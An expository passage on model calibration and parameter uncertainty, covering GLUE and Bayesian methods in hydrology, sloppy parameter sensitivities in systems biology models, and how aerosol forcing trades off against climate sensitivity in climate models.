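In *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) answered that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE. A modeller can use a formal likelihood in step 4, and GLUE is then coherent under the right assumptions about the errors. But those assumptions are very strong, and Beven and colleagues doubt that they hold for real catchments.

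A formal likelihood treats errors as random draws that average out over a long record. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* contrasts such errors with epistemic ones, which come from lack of knowledge. A sparse network of rain gauges may miss the most intense part of one storm and overestimate the rainfall in the next. In some events, more water appears to leave the catchment than fell on it. Such data can mislead a calibration, and the errors may follow no stable pattern that a statistical model could learn.

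If a modeller treats such errors as random noise anyway, a standard Gaussian formula applied to 1,000 daily flows makes setting A about 10⁸³ times as likely as setting D. Only A's forecast then remains in the result.

Suppose that in the one-parameter example the true c is 0.5, but the gauge catches only 90% of the rain, an error that doesn't average out. The best-fitting value is then 0.556, however long the record. If rainfall follows an exponential distribution, the 95% confidence interval after 10,000 measurements runs from 0.553 to 0.558 and excludes the true value. GLUE's accepted range runs from 0.37 to 0.74 and includes it, but this is partly luck, because the threshold of 0.7 wasn't based on the gauge's error. A threshold of 0.89 would have given a range of 0.51 to 0.60, which also excludes the true value.

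The formal method gives an uncertainty range of the right width if its description of the errors is right, but it can be badly overconfident otherwise. GLUE guards against overconfidence with a margin that the modeller chooses largely by judgement. Beven accepts that formal methods suit real-time flood forecasting, where new measurements continually correct the simulator. He objects to using them to simulate conditions for which there are no measurements yet.

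### A comparison on two rivers

Statisticians can also respond by modelling the errors better. Vrugt and colleagues did this for two US rivers, the Leaf River and the French Broad. They gave each storm in the five-year record its own rainfall multiplier, 57 for one river and 59 for the other, and allowed each day's error to depend on the previous day's. With HYMOD's five parameters, this made 63 and 65 unknowns. They estimated these with DREAM, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm that moves through the space of settings and visits each region in proportion to its probability. The estimation took two million runs, 20 times as many as GLUE.

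The five HYMOD parameters, which GLUE had left almost free, now had narrow distributions. Vrugt and colleagues ask whether weak inference partly causes equifinality, since GLUE attributes errors in the rainfall data and the model equations to the parameters. The two methods' forecasts differed much less than their parameter distributions. The table gives the share of measured flows inside the 95% limits and the average width of those limits, in cubic metres per second. Neither method was fitted to the years in the evaluation period.

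| River and period | Share inside, DREAM | Share inside, GLUE | Width, DREAM | Width, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, calibration | 94.2% | 76.9% | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Leaf, evaluation | 92.2% | 72.1% | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| French Broad, calibration | 94.8% | 88.4% | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| French Broad, evaluation | 93.2% | 88.8% | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Vrugt and colleagues conclude that the two methods can give very similar estimates of total uncertainty. That is fair for the widths of the limits, but it overstates how well GLUE's limits covered the observed flows. On the Leaf River, 28% of the flows in the evaluation period fell outside GLUE's limits, when only 5% should have. The limits were too narrow during some storms because GLUE made no allowance for errors in the rainfall data, although critics had often accused it of exaggerating uncertainty.

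Only the formal method had the storm multipliers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing a formal or informal likelihood. A GLUE user could vary the rainfall too, as Beven recommends. The multipliers might also have absorbed faults in HYMOD, as may have happened with the storms adjusted after a dry period. It is somewhat reassuring that most multipliers stayed close to 1, with averages of 0.99 and 0.93. Vrugt and colleagues left checking them against radar measurements of the rain to future work.

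The daily errors on the Leaf River had a correlation of about 0.8 from one day to the next, so for estimating an average, five years of them are equivalent to about 200 independent errors. Beven was right that the usual assumption of independence fails, although in this case a fairly simple correction fixed much of the problem.

### GLUE as approximate Bayesian computation

In 2012, David Nott and colleagues partly reconciled GLUE with Bayesian inference by comparing it to approximate Bayesian computation, a technique from genetics for models whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. In that technique, the researcher draws a setting, simulates a dataset with random noise, and keeps the setting if the result is close enough to the real data. GLUE does nearly the same thing without the noise. Nott and colleagues showed that GLUE's results can count as an exact Bayesian answer for a model with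 an extra error term, and that the modeller's score and threshold determine the form of that error.

Limits of acceptability are the easiest GLUE criterion to restate as a formal likelihood. Suppose a modeller accepts every parameter setting whose simulated flows all stay within 10% of the measured ones, and weights the accepted settings equally. A formal likelihood gives the same result if it treats errors as independent from day to day, equally probable up to 10%, and impossible beyond that. The threshold is therefore a claim about errors that other people can check against the flow record.

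With these limits, a longer record can also shrink GLUE's set of acceptable settings, because each new measurement can remove settings but never add any. An average score like the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, by contrast, may hardly change as the record grows. If the simulator has a real fault, a long enough record may eventually remove every setting.

Mojtaba Sadegh and Jasper Vrugt also used approximate Bayesian computation to connect GLUE with formal statistical methods in 2013. They favoured comparing hydrologically meaningful features of the flow record, so that a mismatch suggests which part of the simulator is wrong. The search still takes a lot of computation, because random draws rarely land in a small acceptable region when there are many parameters. Newer methods train neural networks to reduce this computation.

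### A test with a known answer

The true parameters of a real catchment are unknown, so nobody can check which calibration method finds them. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (Paul and Proistosescu, 2026) avoids this problem by using a climate model's output in place of real observations. The model is a single-column model, which simulates the air above one place with nearly the same physics as a global model. Paul and Proistosescu ran it for a site in the Southern Great Plains of the United States with known values for 31 parameters governing clouds, convection and aerosols, then tried to recover those values from the output.

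The test removed most of Beven's causes of equifinality, leaving only the large number of parameters. The equations were exactly right, the weather inputs were the same, the "observations" contained no noise, and the simulated and observed quantities were identical.

Paul and Proistosescu ran the model with one set of 100 random parameter settings and another of 500. They also trained an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for the model, on each set and used it to try 10,000 more settings. The best setting from each of the four searches matched the average cloud profile with a typical error of about 0.01 in cloud fraction, which runs from 0 to 1. Their parameter values were scattered across the allowed ranges, and each search got only a few parameters right, a different few each time.

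When Paul and Proistosescu replaced the average profile with the full record over time and height, the best-fitting parameters remained just as scattered. They also varied the length of the record from 15 to 120 days. Records of 60 days generally gave the closest fits, with errors near zero for some variables, but the average error in the parameters was still 0.3 to 0.4 on a normalised scale. If 1 on that scale is the full allowed range, a random guess would do about as well, since its typical error would be between 0.29 and 0.58, depending on where in the range the true value lies.

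The search failed partly because it was coarse. Even a grid with only two values for each of 31 parameters has about two billion settings, so 500 or 10,000 draws were unlikely to land near the true one. With no noise, the true setting fits perfectly, and an exhaustive search might have found it. The more important finding is that the searches so easily found near-perfect fits far from the true setting.

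Paul and Proistosescu then used the emulator for Bayesian sampling, which estimates a probability distribution for each parameter. For the nine parameters with the most influence on the output, the error fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. They present this as a clear improvement on picking the best fit, but the comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method because the earlier error figure is not limited to these nine parameters. The method also gave high probability to wrong values for at least one parameter, which sets the extra warmth of rising air in the convection scheme. Parameters with little influence on any of the observed variables remained unknown.

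## Sloppy models and how their sensitivities are measured

Paul and Proistosescu found near-perfect fits far from the true parameter values, but a random search doesn't show how tightly a record constrains each combination of parameters. Systems biologists get this information from the Fisher information matrix. In 2007 a group at Cornell University used the matrix to argue that sloppiness is universal in models of living cells. Other modellers have since disputed how general sloppiness is and whether it prevents anyone from estimating the parameters.

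### From the misfit to the matrix

Suppose that a setting θ* reproduces the measurements perfectly, and a modeller wants to know how fast the fit worsens nearby. The rate constants in one model may differ by factors of a million and have different units, so modellers usually work with the logarithm of each parameter. Write xⱼ for the change in ln θⱼ. Then xⱼ = 0.1 means a rise of about 10%, whatever the units. For small changes, the simulated value for measurement i shifts by

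Δyᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ ∂yᵢ/∂ln θⱼ.

With Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−SSE/2σ²). Squaring the shifts and adding them up gives the exponent:

SSE/2σ² = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Fⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ, where Fⱼₖ = (1/σ²) Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂ln θⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂ln θₖ).

The numbers Fⱼₖ form the Fisher information matrix of a least-squares fit. A diagonal entry, such as F₁₁, measures how sensitive the output is to one parameter alone. An off-diagonal entry, such as F₁₂, measures how much the effects of two parameters overlap. If the overlap is large, a change in one parameter can mostly cancel a change in the other.

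For N parameters, the matrix has N perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a number μ called its eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector, the double sum reduces to a single term, and the likelihood at a distance s from θ* falls as exp(−μs²/2), a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√μ. If one eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller than another, the uncertainty along its eigenvector is ten times larger.

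Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. If the modeller accepts every setting whose exponent stays below some limit, the acceptable set is an ellipse for two parameters and an ellipsoid for more. Each axis lies along an eigenvector and has a length proportional to 1/√μ, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

### Two decays that are hard to separate

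Suppose an instrument records the combined signal of two substances that decay at different rates:

y = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t), with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.2.

The instrument observes the signal continuously from t = 0 onwards, so the sum over measurements becomes an integral. The noise affects only the overall scale of the matrix, so σ can be 1. The derivative of the output with respect to ln k is −kt e^(−kt), which gives

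Fⱼₖ = ∫₀^∞ kⱼkₖ t² e^(−(kⱼ+kₖ)t) dt = 2kⱼkₖ/(kⱼ + kₖ)³.

The entries are F₁₁ = 2/2³ = 0.2500, F₂₂ = 2.88/2.4³ = 0.2083 and F₁₂ = 2.4/2.2³ = 0.2254. The eigenvalues are 0.4555 and 0.0028, and their ratio is about 162. Since √162 is 12.7, the ellipse is nearly 13 times as long as it is wide.

The two rates rise or fall together in the stiff direction, while one rises and the other falls in the sloppy direction. Raising both rates by 10% moves the curve, which starts at a height of 2, by up to 0.07. Raising k₁ by 9.5% and lowering k₂ by 8.7%, so that both equal 1.095, moves it by at most 0.003. The data therefore constrain the average rate well but the ratio of the rates only weakly. If the stiff combination is known to within 1%, the sloppy one is known only to within about 13%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so reducing that 13% to 1% would take 162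 times as much data.

The uncertainty of a single parameter depends on what the modeller knows about the others. If k₂ were known, the standard deviation of ln k₁ would be 1/√F₁₁ = 2, in units set by the noise. When k₂ is unknown, it is √[(F⁻¹)₁₁] = 12.8, more than six times as large.

Adding a third substance with a decay rate of 1.44 widens the spread of the eigenvalues. They are then 0.62, 0.010 and 0.000056, so the largest is about 11,000 times the smallest, and the longest axis of the ellipsoid is about 105 times the shortest. Each added decay introduces a combination of rates that the data constrain far less than the previous one. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) uses a sum of 48 exponentials as a simple test problem with the full sloppy pattern.

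### The survey of 17 cell models

The evidence for universality comes mainly from *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007), which examined 17 published models, mostly from the online repository BioModels. The models describe daily rhythms, metabolism, cell division and signalling, and have from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. All are systems of differential equations for the amounts of different molecules in a cell.

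Most of these models came without data suitable for a fit, so the survey measured how far each model's output moves from its own output at the published parameter values θ*. For one kind of molecule s under one set of experimental conditions c, lasting a time T, the misfit is

χ²(θ) = (1/2T) ∫₀ᵀ [(yₛ,c(θ, t) − yₛ,c(θ*, t))/σₛ]² dt,

where σₛ is the largest amount of that molecule in any of the conditions. The survey averaged this over all the molecules in the model and, where feasible, all the conditions that the original modellers had considered. It then calculated the matrix of second derivatives in log-parameters, which is the Fisher information matrix for a fit to perfect, continuous data.

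In 16 of the 17 models the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the longest axis of the ellipsoid was more than a thousand times the shortest. The eigenvalues were also roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a modeller who wants to keep only the important combinations has no natural cutoff.

The axes of the ellipsoid rarely lined up with single parameters. To measure this, Gutenkunst and colleagues took each parameter's uncertainty when all the others are known and divided it by the parameter's uncertainty when they are not. The ratio is 1 if an axis lies along that parameter. For k₁ in the two-decay example it is 2/12.8, or 0.16. Few parameters in the survey had a ratio close to 1, and even the stiffest directions often mixed many parameters, so a modeller can't use them directly as a list of the reactions that matter.

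The survey also calculated how precisely a very good experiment would determine each model's parameters. It assumed that the model was exactly right and that there were 100 data points per parameter, or 4,800 for a model with 48 parameters. Each point had an error of 10% of the measured molecule's largest amount. In most of the models, many parameters still had an uncertainty above 100%, which the survey defines as a 95% confidence interval whose top is more than twice its bottom.

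These results describe each model at one set of parameter values, which in most cases the original modellers had not systematically fitted or measured. In *Benchmark problems for dynamic modeling of intracellular processes*, Hass, Loos and colleagues (2019) later calculated the eigenvalues for 20 cell models at their best fits to real rather than simulated data. In 19 of them the eigenvalues spanned more than six orders of magnitude, and in most of those more than 15.

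That strongly supports the Cornell group's observation, although Hass and colleagues attribute part of the spread to parameters that the data could not identify at all. The exception was a plant enzyme model with 13 parameters and 77 data points. Its eigenvalues spanned only 2.13 orders of magnitude, which Hass and colleagues take as a sign that the spread depends on how the experiments are designed.

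### The ribbon of possible outputs

To explain why models of such different things share this pattern, *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2009) examines the set of outputs that a model can produce. If a modeller samples the two-decay signal at t = 1/3, 1 and 3, each pair of rates gives three numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. The points for all possible pairs form a curved surface. The measured data are also a point in this space, and the sum of squared errors for a pair of rates is the squared distance from its point to the data. Fitting the model means finding the point on the surface closest to the data.

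The surface has edges even though the rates have no upper limit. One edge is the limit where k₁ goes to infinity, so that the first substance disappears before the first measurement and adds nothing to the signal. Another is the limit where k₁ goes to zero and the substance adds a constant 1. The surface also has an edge where k₁ = k₂, where it folds back on itself because swapping the two rates gives the same output.

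With more parameters and measurements, the surface has more dimensions and its widths become very unequal. Like a ribbon, which is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick, the surface is far narrower in each successive dimension. It has this shape because the curves are smooth. Once a few measurements have fixed a smooth curve at some points, it can't vary much between them.

Suppose a curve is a sum of any number of decaying exponentials with positive weights, and that it equals 1 at t = 0 and 0.37 at t = 1. It can still take any value between 0.37 and 0.78 at t = 1/4, and between 0.37 and 0.47 at t = 3/4. If a measurement then fixes the curve at 0.49 at t = 1/2, the middle of its possible range there, these ranges shrink to between 0.56 and 0.65 at t = 1/4 and between 0.41 and 0.42 at t = 3/4.

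Transtrum, Machta and Sethna show that this continues, using interpolation theory, which deals with the error in drawing a smooth curve through known points. Each additional measurement narrows the remaining range by a roughly constant factor, as long as the measurements are close together compared with the time over which the output changes. The widths of the surface therefore decrease in roughly even steps on a logarithmic scale, as the eigenvalues do. In a model with eight parameters, the widths and the square roots of the eigenvalues both spanned about four orders of magnitude and followed each other closely.

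A few parameter combinations largely determine how well the model fits the data, because movement across the ribbon's thin dimensions is too small to measure. Suppose the ribbon's widths, in units of the measurement noise, are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. To match the data, the modeller has to set the combinations corresponding to the first two widths correctly, and perhaps the third. The last two can take any value, including zero or infinity, without changing the output by as much as the noise.

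The edges also explain why automatic fitting often fails. When a search algorithm drifts towards an edge, some parameters move towards zero or infinity, where changing them hardly alters the output, and the algorithm gets stuck. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna started several standard algorithms near an edge and had them fit four exponentials to data with a known perfect fit. The algorithms' success rates ranged from 8% to 33%. A correction based on the geometry of the surface raised the highest of these rates to 65%.

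The interpolation argument was informal, but a later proof made it rigorous for some models. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews the proof, which covers least-squares fits with sufficiently smooth outputs. In the simplest case, the output is a power series in t whose coefficients all lie between −1 and 1. If the measurements run from t = −0.5 to t = 0.5, everything after the first ten terms adds up to at most 0.5¹⁰/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.002. The first ten coefficients therefore determine the output to within about 0.002, even if the model has a thousand parameters. Similar bounds apply to sums of exponentials, the speeds of enzyme reactions and the number of infected people in a simple epidemic model.

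A rival explanation is that cells combine very fast and very slow reactions, which alone would spread the eigenvalues. To test this, Gutenkunst and colleagues set all the rate constants and concentrations to 1 in a model of how cells respond to growth factors. The eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude, roughly evenly. Quinn and colleagues accept that differences in time scale add to the spread, but point out that these differences don't explain why the eigenvalues are so evenly spaced.

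### How universal is sloppiness?

*Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* includes a problem that is not sloppy, fitting a plane to scattered data, where all the eigenvalues have roughly the same size. The Cornell group never claimed that every model is sloppy. It uses "universal" as statistical physicists do, for a shared property with a deep common cause, which individual models may lack, so the claim is hard to refute by counting exceptions. The ribbon argument is easier to test because it specifies that the pattern should occur in models with smooth outputs and many parameters whose effects overlap. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna expected the pattern not to hold for chaotic models or for models whose parameters the data measure one by one.

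How sloppy a model appears can depend as much on the choice of measurements as on the equations. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) simulates a chain of 14 chemical substances with 16 unknown parameters, using 56 data points in every case. The eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude when only the first and last substances were measured, but about six when all 14 were measured with four data points each. In a model of ethanol production, 30 well-timed samples of each quantity gave a smaller spread than 60 evenly spaced ones.

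Random noise in the data can also change the spread of eigenvalues, because it moves the best fit, and the matrix depends on the parameter values at which it is calculated. Chis and colleagues fitted a model of six interacting genes to 200 simulated datasets that differed only in their noise. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue ranged from about 10¹² to 10²⁰. A published measure of a model's sloppiness therefore depends on the data and the fit as well as the model.

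Modellers don't agree on how widely a model's eigenvalues must spread for it to count as sloppy. Chis and colleagues use a factor of about a thousand and Hass and colleagues a factor of a million, so the growth-factor model with all its constants set to 1 is sloppy by the first standard but not the second. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) defines sloppiness by a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, which is nearly the opposite of the even spacing that the Cornell group reported.

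A more basic objection is that the eigenvalues depend on how the modeller expresses the parameters. In the two-decay example, using k₁ and k₂ themselves instead of their logarithms changes the eigenvalue ratio only from 162 to 173. But if the modeller then records k₂ in a unit a thousand times smaller, so that its value is 1,200, the ratio rises to about 70 million, even though the model and its forecasts are unchanged. Using logarithms removes the effect of units, but not the effect of other choices about how to express the parameters. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that a suitable change of parameters can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers.

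Gutenkunst and colleagues reply that the choice is not arbitrary, because rate constants and binding strengths are what experiments and evolution act on. This is reasonable for a cell, but less convincing for a simulator whose parameters are partly conventions. In the research growth law, for example, a modeller could treat either β or the exponent 1 − β as the parameter, and the logarithms of the two give different eigenvalues. The ribbon provides a better answer because its widths are distances between outputs, which, as Transtrum and colleagues note, stay the same however the modeller labels the parameters.

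The matrix is also only a local approximation. The two-decay example is sloppy because the rates are close together. With k₂ = 10 instead of 1.2, the eigenvalue ratio falls to about 10. The ellipse can be inaccurate even close to the original setting. Moving the two rates towards each other until they are equal increases the misfit by only a quarter of what the matrix predicts. Moving them further, until they have swapped values, brings the misfit back to zero, while the matrix predicts continued growth.

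The Cornell group knew about this problem. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* reports that the local approximation greatly overstated the uncertainty of one forecast from the growth-factor model, and warns that it can understate it in other cases. The paper recommends Monte Carlo sampling, the method used with DREAM on the two rivers. Gutenkunst and colleagues add that extensive sampling of the growth-factor model confirmed the sloppy pattern in the full misfit. That addresses the problem for one model, but the survey's results for the other 16 rest on the local matrix.

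### Sloppy parameters that data can still determine

An eigenvalue of exactly zero corresponds to structural non-identifiability. The research growth law has a zero eigenvalue when the record contains only steady growth, which determines the ratio of λ to β but not their individual values.

Unlike a zero eigenvalue, a very small one means that enough data would eventually determine the parameter combination. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* found no zero eigenvalues in a model of growing clusters of cells, but the largest was about a billion times the smallest. Noise-free data would identify the model's parameters, but the available measurements did not.

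Quinn and colleagues say that the Cornell group's work concerns these small eigenvalues, not the zeros. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) points out that rounding in a numerical calculation of the matrix makes a true zero indistinguishable from a tiny positive number. A modeller has to analyse the model's equations to find out which it is.

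Chis and colleagues checked six sloppy models, including the growth-factor model, and found that perfect data would determine every parameter in all six, at least within a neighbourhood of the true value. They also simulated noisy experiments on the chain of 14 substances, designed to estimate its parameters precisely. These brought the average confidence interval down to 4.7% and the widest to 10.5%, although the model was still sloppy. The figures rely on the same local matrix and assume that the equations are exactly right, so real experiments would probably do worse. But they show that a sloppy model can have well-determined parameters.

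Sloppiness is a ratio, whereas the uncertainty of a parameter depends on the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. If better data halve every axis, every uncertainty halves but the ratio does not change. Reducing sloppiness can even be the wrong aim. For the six-gene model, Chis and colleagues chose one set of experiments to minimise the ratio of the eigenvalues and another to make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. The second set left the model about 24 times as sloppy as the first did, but its average confidence interval was 17%, compared with 23% for the first.

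White and colleagues, who include Transtrum, agree that sloppiness and non-identifiability are distinct and note that there are examples of models with both, either one alone, or neither. For log-parameters, they put the boundary at an eigenvalue of about 1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one unit in the natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.7 in the parameter.

| | Data determine the parameters | Data leave some parameters loose |
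|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | The standard cosmological model, fitted to the cosmic microwave background | Most models of cell signalling |
| Not sloppy | Many linear regressions, such as fitting a plane | Models with a clean split between fast and slow processes |

In Quinn and colleagues' cosmological example, the model is sloppy even though it has few parameters. Measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe are still precise enough to determine every parameter, which means that even the ribbon's thinnest dimension is wider than the noise.

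Chis and colleagues contradict the Cornell group less than they claimed. Gutenkunst and colleagues wrote that precise parameter values would remain hard to get by fitting a model's overall behaviour, even with a lot of data, but that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would not give sloppy sensitivities. Chis and colleagues were right that a sloppy spectrum alone doesn't prove that the parameters can't be identified, and their advice to test identifiability directly is sound. They also complained that many modellers cited sloppiness to justify finding several parameter values that fit equally well, usually without looking for the cause.

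Researchers still disagree about whether precise parameter values are worth the effort. Quinn and colleagues accept that a rather large number of experiments could in principle determine every parameter of the growth-factor model, but they doubt the value of doing so because such a model's equations only approximate the chemistry. Its fitted parameters absorb the effects of details the modeller left out, and experiments precise enough to determine them may instead expose flaws in the equations that hardly affect the behaviour of interest.

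## When forecasts stay tight although parameters are loose

A precise forecast may not require precise parameter values. The Cornell group's growth-factor model gave a narrow forecast of how a cell would respond with one of its signalling pathways blocked, although the data left all the model's parameters loose. Climate simulators, by contrast, gave closely matching figures for the warming of the twentieth century, but their figures for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide differed by a factor of two or more. The two cases differ in which combinations of parameters the forecast depends on.

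### The variance of a forecast

Let z be the quantity to forecast, such as the flow of a river on a certain day. A small change in the parameters changes it by

Δz = Σₖ sₖuₖ,

where uₖ is the distance moved along the k-th eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix and sₖ is the forecast's sensitivity in that direction. After a fit, uₖ has a standard deviation of 1/√μₖ, where μₖ is the eigenvalue, and the errors along different eigenvectors are independent. The variances of independent errors add up, so

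Var(z) = Σₖ sₖ²/μₖ.

In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues give an equivalent formula in terms of the original parameters. Like the matrix, this formula is a first-order approximation that holds near the best fit.

Suppose a model has two eigenvalues, 100 and 0.01. The data determine the stiff combination with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the sloppy one with a standard deviation of 10. On a natural-log scale, 10 is a factor of about 22,000, so the data barely constrain the sloppy combination. The table compares two forecasts from this model.

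| Sensitivity (stiff, sloppy) | Variance from the stiff direction | Variance from the sloppy direction | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.001) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 100 | about 10 |

Both forecasts come from the same model and the same data, but the second is a hundred times less certain. According to Transtrum and colleagues, a forecast is safe if it depends on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data. By the formula, the sloppy direction contributes no more variance than the stiff one only if the forecast's sensitivity to it is smaller by at least the square root of the ratio of the eigenvalues. That factor is 100 here, and 1,000 in a model whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of a million.

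The measured quantities meet this condition automatically. Each eigenvalue is the sum of all the measurements' squared sensitivities to its parameter direction, divided by the noise variance σ². If an eigenvalue is tiny, every measured quantity must be nearly insensitive to that direction. Over a record of M measurements, the fitted values have an average variance of Nσ²/M, where N is the number of parameters. The eigenvalues cancel when the variances are summed, so this average is the same however sloppy the model is. A forecast of something that behaves much like the measured quantities will be about as reliable as the fitted values.

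The two decaying substances from earlier, with rates k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.2, show how this protection can disappear. Suppose the data determine the stiff combination of the rates to within 1% and the sloppy one to within about 13%. By the formula, the uncertainty of the combined signal at t = 2 is about 2%. If a chemist removes the second substance and forecasts the signal of the first alone, the uncertainty at t = 2 rises to about 17%. That forecast depends on k₁ alone, but the data mostly determined the average of the two rates.

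### The growth-factor forecast

The growth-factor model describes how signals travel inside PC12 cells, a rat cell line, after a growth factor reaches the cell surface. Kevin Brown and colleagues built it from 29 differential equations with 48 parameters. They fitted all the parameters together to 68 data points from 14 experiments, most of them Western blots, which estimate how much of a protein a sample contains.

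In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, a survey of 17 cell models, Gutenkunst and colleagues report that fitting one 48-parameter model left every parameter with a 95% confidence interval spanning more than a factor of 50. A modeller who looked only at these intervals might have discarded the model.

ERK is a protein that passes on growth signals, and its activity rises and falls after a cell receives epidermal growth factor. Brown and colleagues used the model to forecast how ERK activity would change over time with PI3K, an enzyme in one branch of the network, blocked. The fit had not included this experiment. They ran the model with a large sample of the parameter settings that fitted the data, and the resulting curves stayed close together. Experiments later confirmed some of the model's forecasts for interventions like this one.

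Transtrum and colleagues describe a reduction that largely resolves the concern that the model, with 48 parameters and only 68 data points, could have fitted almost anything. The procedure repeatedly pushes the least important combination of parameters to its limit, usually zero or infinity. This shrank the model to six equations and 12 parameters. The smaller model fits the same data, makes the same forecasts and is no longer sloppy. One of its parameters is the product of four original parameters divided by the product of three others. The experiments had therefore determined about a dozen combinations of the original parameters, and those were enough for the forecast.

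### Measuring every parameter separately

Gutenkunst and colleagues also asked how precisely a laboratory would have to measure the individual parameters to make the ERK forecast as tight as the fit had made it. With PI3K blocked, and another branch inactive because it responds only to a different growth factor, 24 parameters still affected the outcome. They drew 1,000 random sets of values around the original best fit, with the spread that a given measurement precision would leave, and ran the model with each set.

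Gutenkunst and colleagues found that all 24 parameters had to be accurate to within 25%. They note that measuring even one such parameter that precisely in a living cell would be challenging with the methods of the time. They then kept 23 of the measurements but allowed a thousandfold range, as an informed guess might, for the rate at which one protein, Raf1, activates the next, Mek. The forecast became so wide that it would probably have been useless. Leaving out the measurement of any one of about 18 of the 24 parameters had a similar effect.

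Every parameter in this second test, including the missing one, had a narrower range than in the original fit. The forecast was still far worse, because errors from separate measurements are independent and do not cancel. Errors cancel after a collective fit because an acceptable setting has to match the data, so if one rate is too high, others have shifted to compensate.

The two-direction model reproduces this result. Two parameters, a and b, rise together in the stiff direction (eigenvalue 100), while a rises and b falls in the sloppy direction (eigenvalue 0.01). The forecast has a sensitivity of 1 in the stiff direction and 0 in the sloppy one. The table gives standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.

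| Source of the parameter values | a | b | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective fit | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Both measured precisely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a measured precisely, b within a thousandfold range | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The collective fit leaves each parameter uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand, yet it gives as good a forecast as measuring both to within about 10%. In the last row, both parameters are known much more precisely than after the fit, but the forecast is 12 times less certain.

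The test favoured direct measurement because it centred the hypothetical measurements on the best-fit values. Real measurements often come from purified proteins in a test tube, where rates can differ from those in a cell, and that error would shift the whole forecast. However, the test covered only one model. Gutenkunst and colleagues report that other forecasts from it were similarly fragile, but a missing measurement might matter less in a model with fewer interacting parts.

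Many simulators take each parameter from a different study. If the modeller enters a best estimate for each, the forecast looks precise but may be far off. If the modeller draws each parameter independently from its plausible range, the forecast will often be too wide, because many combinations contradict the historical record. The modeller can do better by treating the separate estimates as starting ranges and keeping only the combinations that reproduce the behaviour of the whole system.

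The research growth law shows how much this can matter. In the fit to American productivity, the ratio r had a standard error of only about 22%. If λ and β had come from two unrelated studies, with the same values and errors as in that fit, the error in r would have been roughly 76%.

According to Gutenkunst and colleagues, a typical modelling project takes some parameter values from the literature, sets other parameters equal to one another and tunes a few key ones until the output looks right. When this works, they suggest, it may be because a sloppy model needs only one adjustable parameter for each stiff direction. But Transtrum and colleagues point out that modellers seldom know in advance how many stiff directions there are. If there are five and the modeller tunes only three parameters, two stiff combinations keep whatever values the literature supplied.

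### Climate sensitivity and aerosols

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, mostly cool it. Climate scientists express both effects as a forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Early this century, they had good records of greenhouse gases but no standard dataset for aerosols.

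Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, asked why models with very different sensitivities all reproduced the same temperature record. Total human forcing differed by a factor of two between the models and tended to be lower in the more sensitive ones. Much of that difference came from aerosols, whose assumed forcing varied threefold. A sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling could therefore produce similar warming to an insensitive model with weak cooling. The comparison covered nine full climate models and two simpler ones, according to extracts in *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate modelling. All of them simulated the century's warming to within 25%.

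A one-line energy balance shows the trade-off. Suppose the ocean absorbs κ watts per square metre for each degree of warming. With E for the climate sensitivity, F for the total forcing, and 3.7 W/m² as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, the warming is

T = F/(κ + 3.7/E).

*Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) uses an observed warming of 0.7 °C and an ocean heat uptake of 0.7 W/m², so κ is 1. In the table, greenhouse forcing so far is 2.6 W/m², a round figure for illustration, and the aerosol forcing is set so that each setting matches the observed warming.

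| | E = 2 °C | E = 4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol forcing needed to match the record | −0.6 W/m² | −1.25 W/m² |
| Warming so far | 0.7 °C | 0.7 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse and aerosol forcing both double | 1.4 °C | 1.4 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing doubles and aerosols disappear | 1.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
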